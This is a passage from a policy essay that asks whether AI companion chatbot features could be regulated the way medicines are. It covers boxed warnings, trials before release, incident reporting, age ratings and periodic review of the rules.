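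Regulators have drawn different conclusions about boxed warnings. An FDA panel accepted that epilepsy drugs carried a suicide risk but opposed a boxed warning because it expected the warning to do more harm than good, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Extends Antidepressant “Black Box” Warning On Suicidality To Young Adults*. In October 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets and a card for patients, and stressed that it didn't want to discourage people from using the drugs.

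Antidepressant use fell even among people aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings didn't cover. A strict rating for companion features could have similar unintended effects. If it made emotional conversation with any chatbot sound dangerous, some isolated people might give up a chatbot that helped them without finding anything better.

### Is a companion feature like a drug?

| | Medicine | Alcohol and tobacco | Companion feature |
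| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose | Milligrams, set by a doctor | Drinks or cigarettes, chosen by the user | Time and warmth, with no common unit |
| Product | The same for decades | Much the same for decades | Can change overnight |
| Outcome | Symptoms, side effects, deaths | Crashes, deaths, smoking rates | Loneliness, attachment, rare crises |
| Gatekeeper | Doctor and pharmacist | Shop clerk | App store or operator |

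Companion features have something like a dose. In the British trial, researchers varied one model's warmth, and attachment peaked at a moderate level. But their scale applied only to that model, so a regulator couldn't use it to order every company to stay below 0.5. Time is easier to limit, as California's law does, but a time limit counts two hours of chemistry help the same as two hours of confiding in a character, even though the doses are very different.

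A bigger problem is that AI companions are not stable products. Fluoxetine is the same molecule it was in 2004, so a trial from that year still applies. A manufacturer that changes a drug's formula generally has to show the regulator that the new version works like the old one. A companion operator may change its model several times during a year-long trial.

The outcomes of companion features can be measured, but they are less clear-cut than those of drugs, alcohol and tobacco. After a death, a coroner can test the blood for alcohol but has no such test for attachment to a chatbot. Some of the most important outcomes, such as practice at resolving quarrels with friends, have no agreed measure. Researchers could count suicide attempts in randomised trials of antidepressants, but they have still argued for over twenty years about the effects of the suicide-risk warning.

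The comparison with prescription drugs fails most clearly on who controls access. A doctor can prescribe an antidepressant to a severely depressed 11-year-old, refuse it to a 16-year-old who is merely unhappy, and see both again in two weeks. An app store has at most a user's birth date. Companions are sold more like alcohol, to anyone who looks or claims to be old enough, so a desperately lonely 19-year-old gets every feature while a contented 17-year-old may get none. California gives parents part of the doctor's role, but they have no training for it and may not know that their child is struggling. A prescriber would make more sense for a therapeutic chatbot that a clinic recommends to its own patients.

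### What regulators could borrow

Trials before release are the most valuable part of the drug model, and operators could run them more cheaply than drug companies can. A trial needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious incidents from 2% to 4%, and about 11,700 in each group for a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. The second would be a very large drug trial, but a large chatbot company could recruit that many people by giving a new feature to some consenting users before others. It could start with adults and move to 16- and 17-year-olds if nothing went wrong.

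Users might tell a warm character about more of their suicidal thoughts simply because they trust it more. So researchers would need to count the incidents using a source outside the chat, such as a confidential survey or, with consent, medical records.

California will require risk assessments before release, which is a step in this direction, though a company could presumably write one without running a trial. Companies may need an incentive to run trials. A 1997 American law rewarded drug companies for studying their adult medicines in children, and the FDA's data on antidepressants came largely from trials the law encouraged. A rating board could similarly offer a lower age tier to operators that had tested a feature on teenagers, but Germany's experience with games suggests that a lower rating alone would persuade few companies to do so.

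The requirement to prove a benefit wouldn't transfer well from drugs to companion features. A drug company must show that its product treats a condition, but someone who talks to a fictional bookseller for fun isn't treating a condition. Novels and video games couldn't pass that test either. It would be fairer to ask for evidence about harm, and to require proof of benefit only from operators that advertise one, such as relief from loneliness.

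Incident reporting would cost little to introduce. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report side effects, and a similar form for chatbots could ask for the user's age, the model version and the features in use. Reports can give early notice of a problem. Those linking antidepressants with suicidal behaviour rose in the United States and Britain before the official warnings, according to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*. But reports also increase after news stories, and they include people who were already in danger. A regulator should use them to decide what to investigate, and would also need the number of users to compare products.

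Regulators should be able to move a product up or down a risk tier. The FDA gave montelukast a boxed warning 12 years after the drug's first warning, which would be far too slow for an AI product that changes every few months. Khan and colleagues mention that the FDA also removed a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects from bupropion in 2016, after a large trial found no increase in serious ones.

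A fixed review date would help regulators assess companion rules. Britain tightened its rules on isotretinoin, an acne drug with possible psychiatric side effects, in 2023, and the MHRA announced changes in January 2026 after reviewing their impact. A review of companion rules would need figures from before they took effect. The researchers who studied the antidepressant warning had to use records that health plans kept for other purposes. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only a few weeks remain to run a baseline survey of teenagers there.
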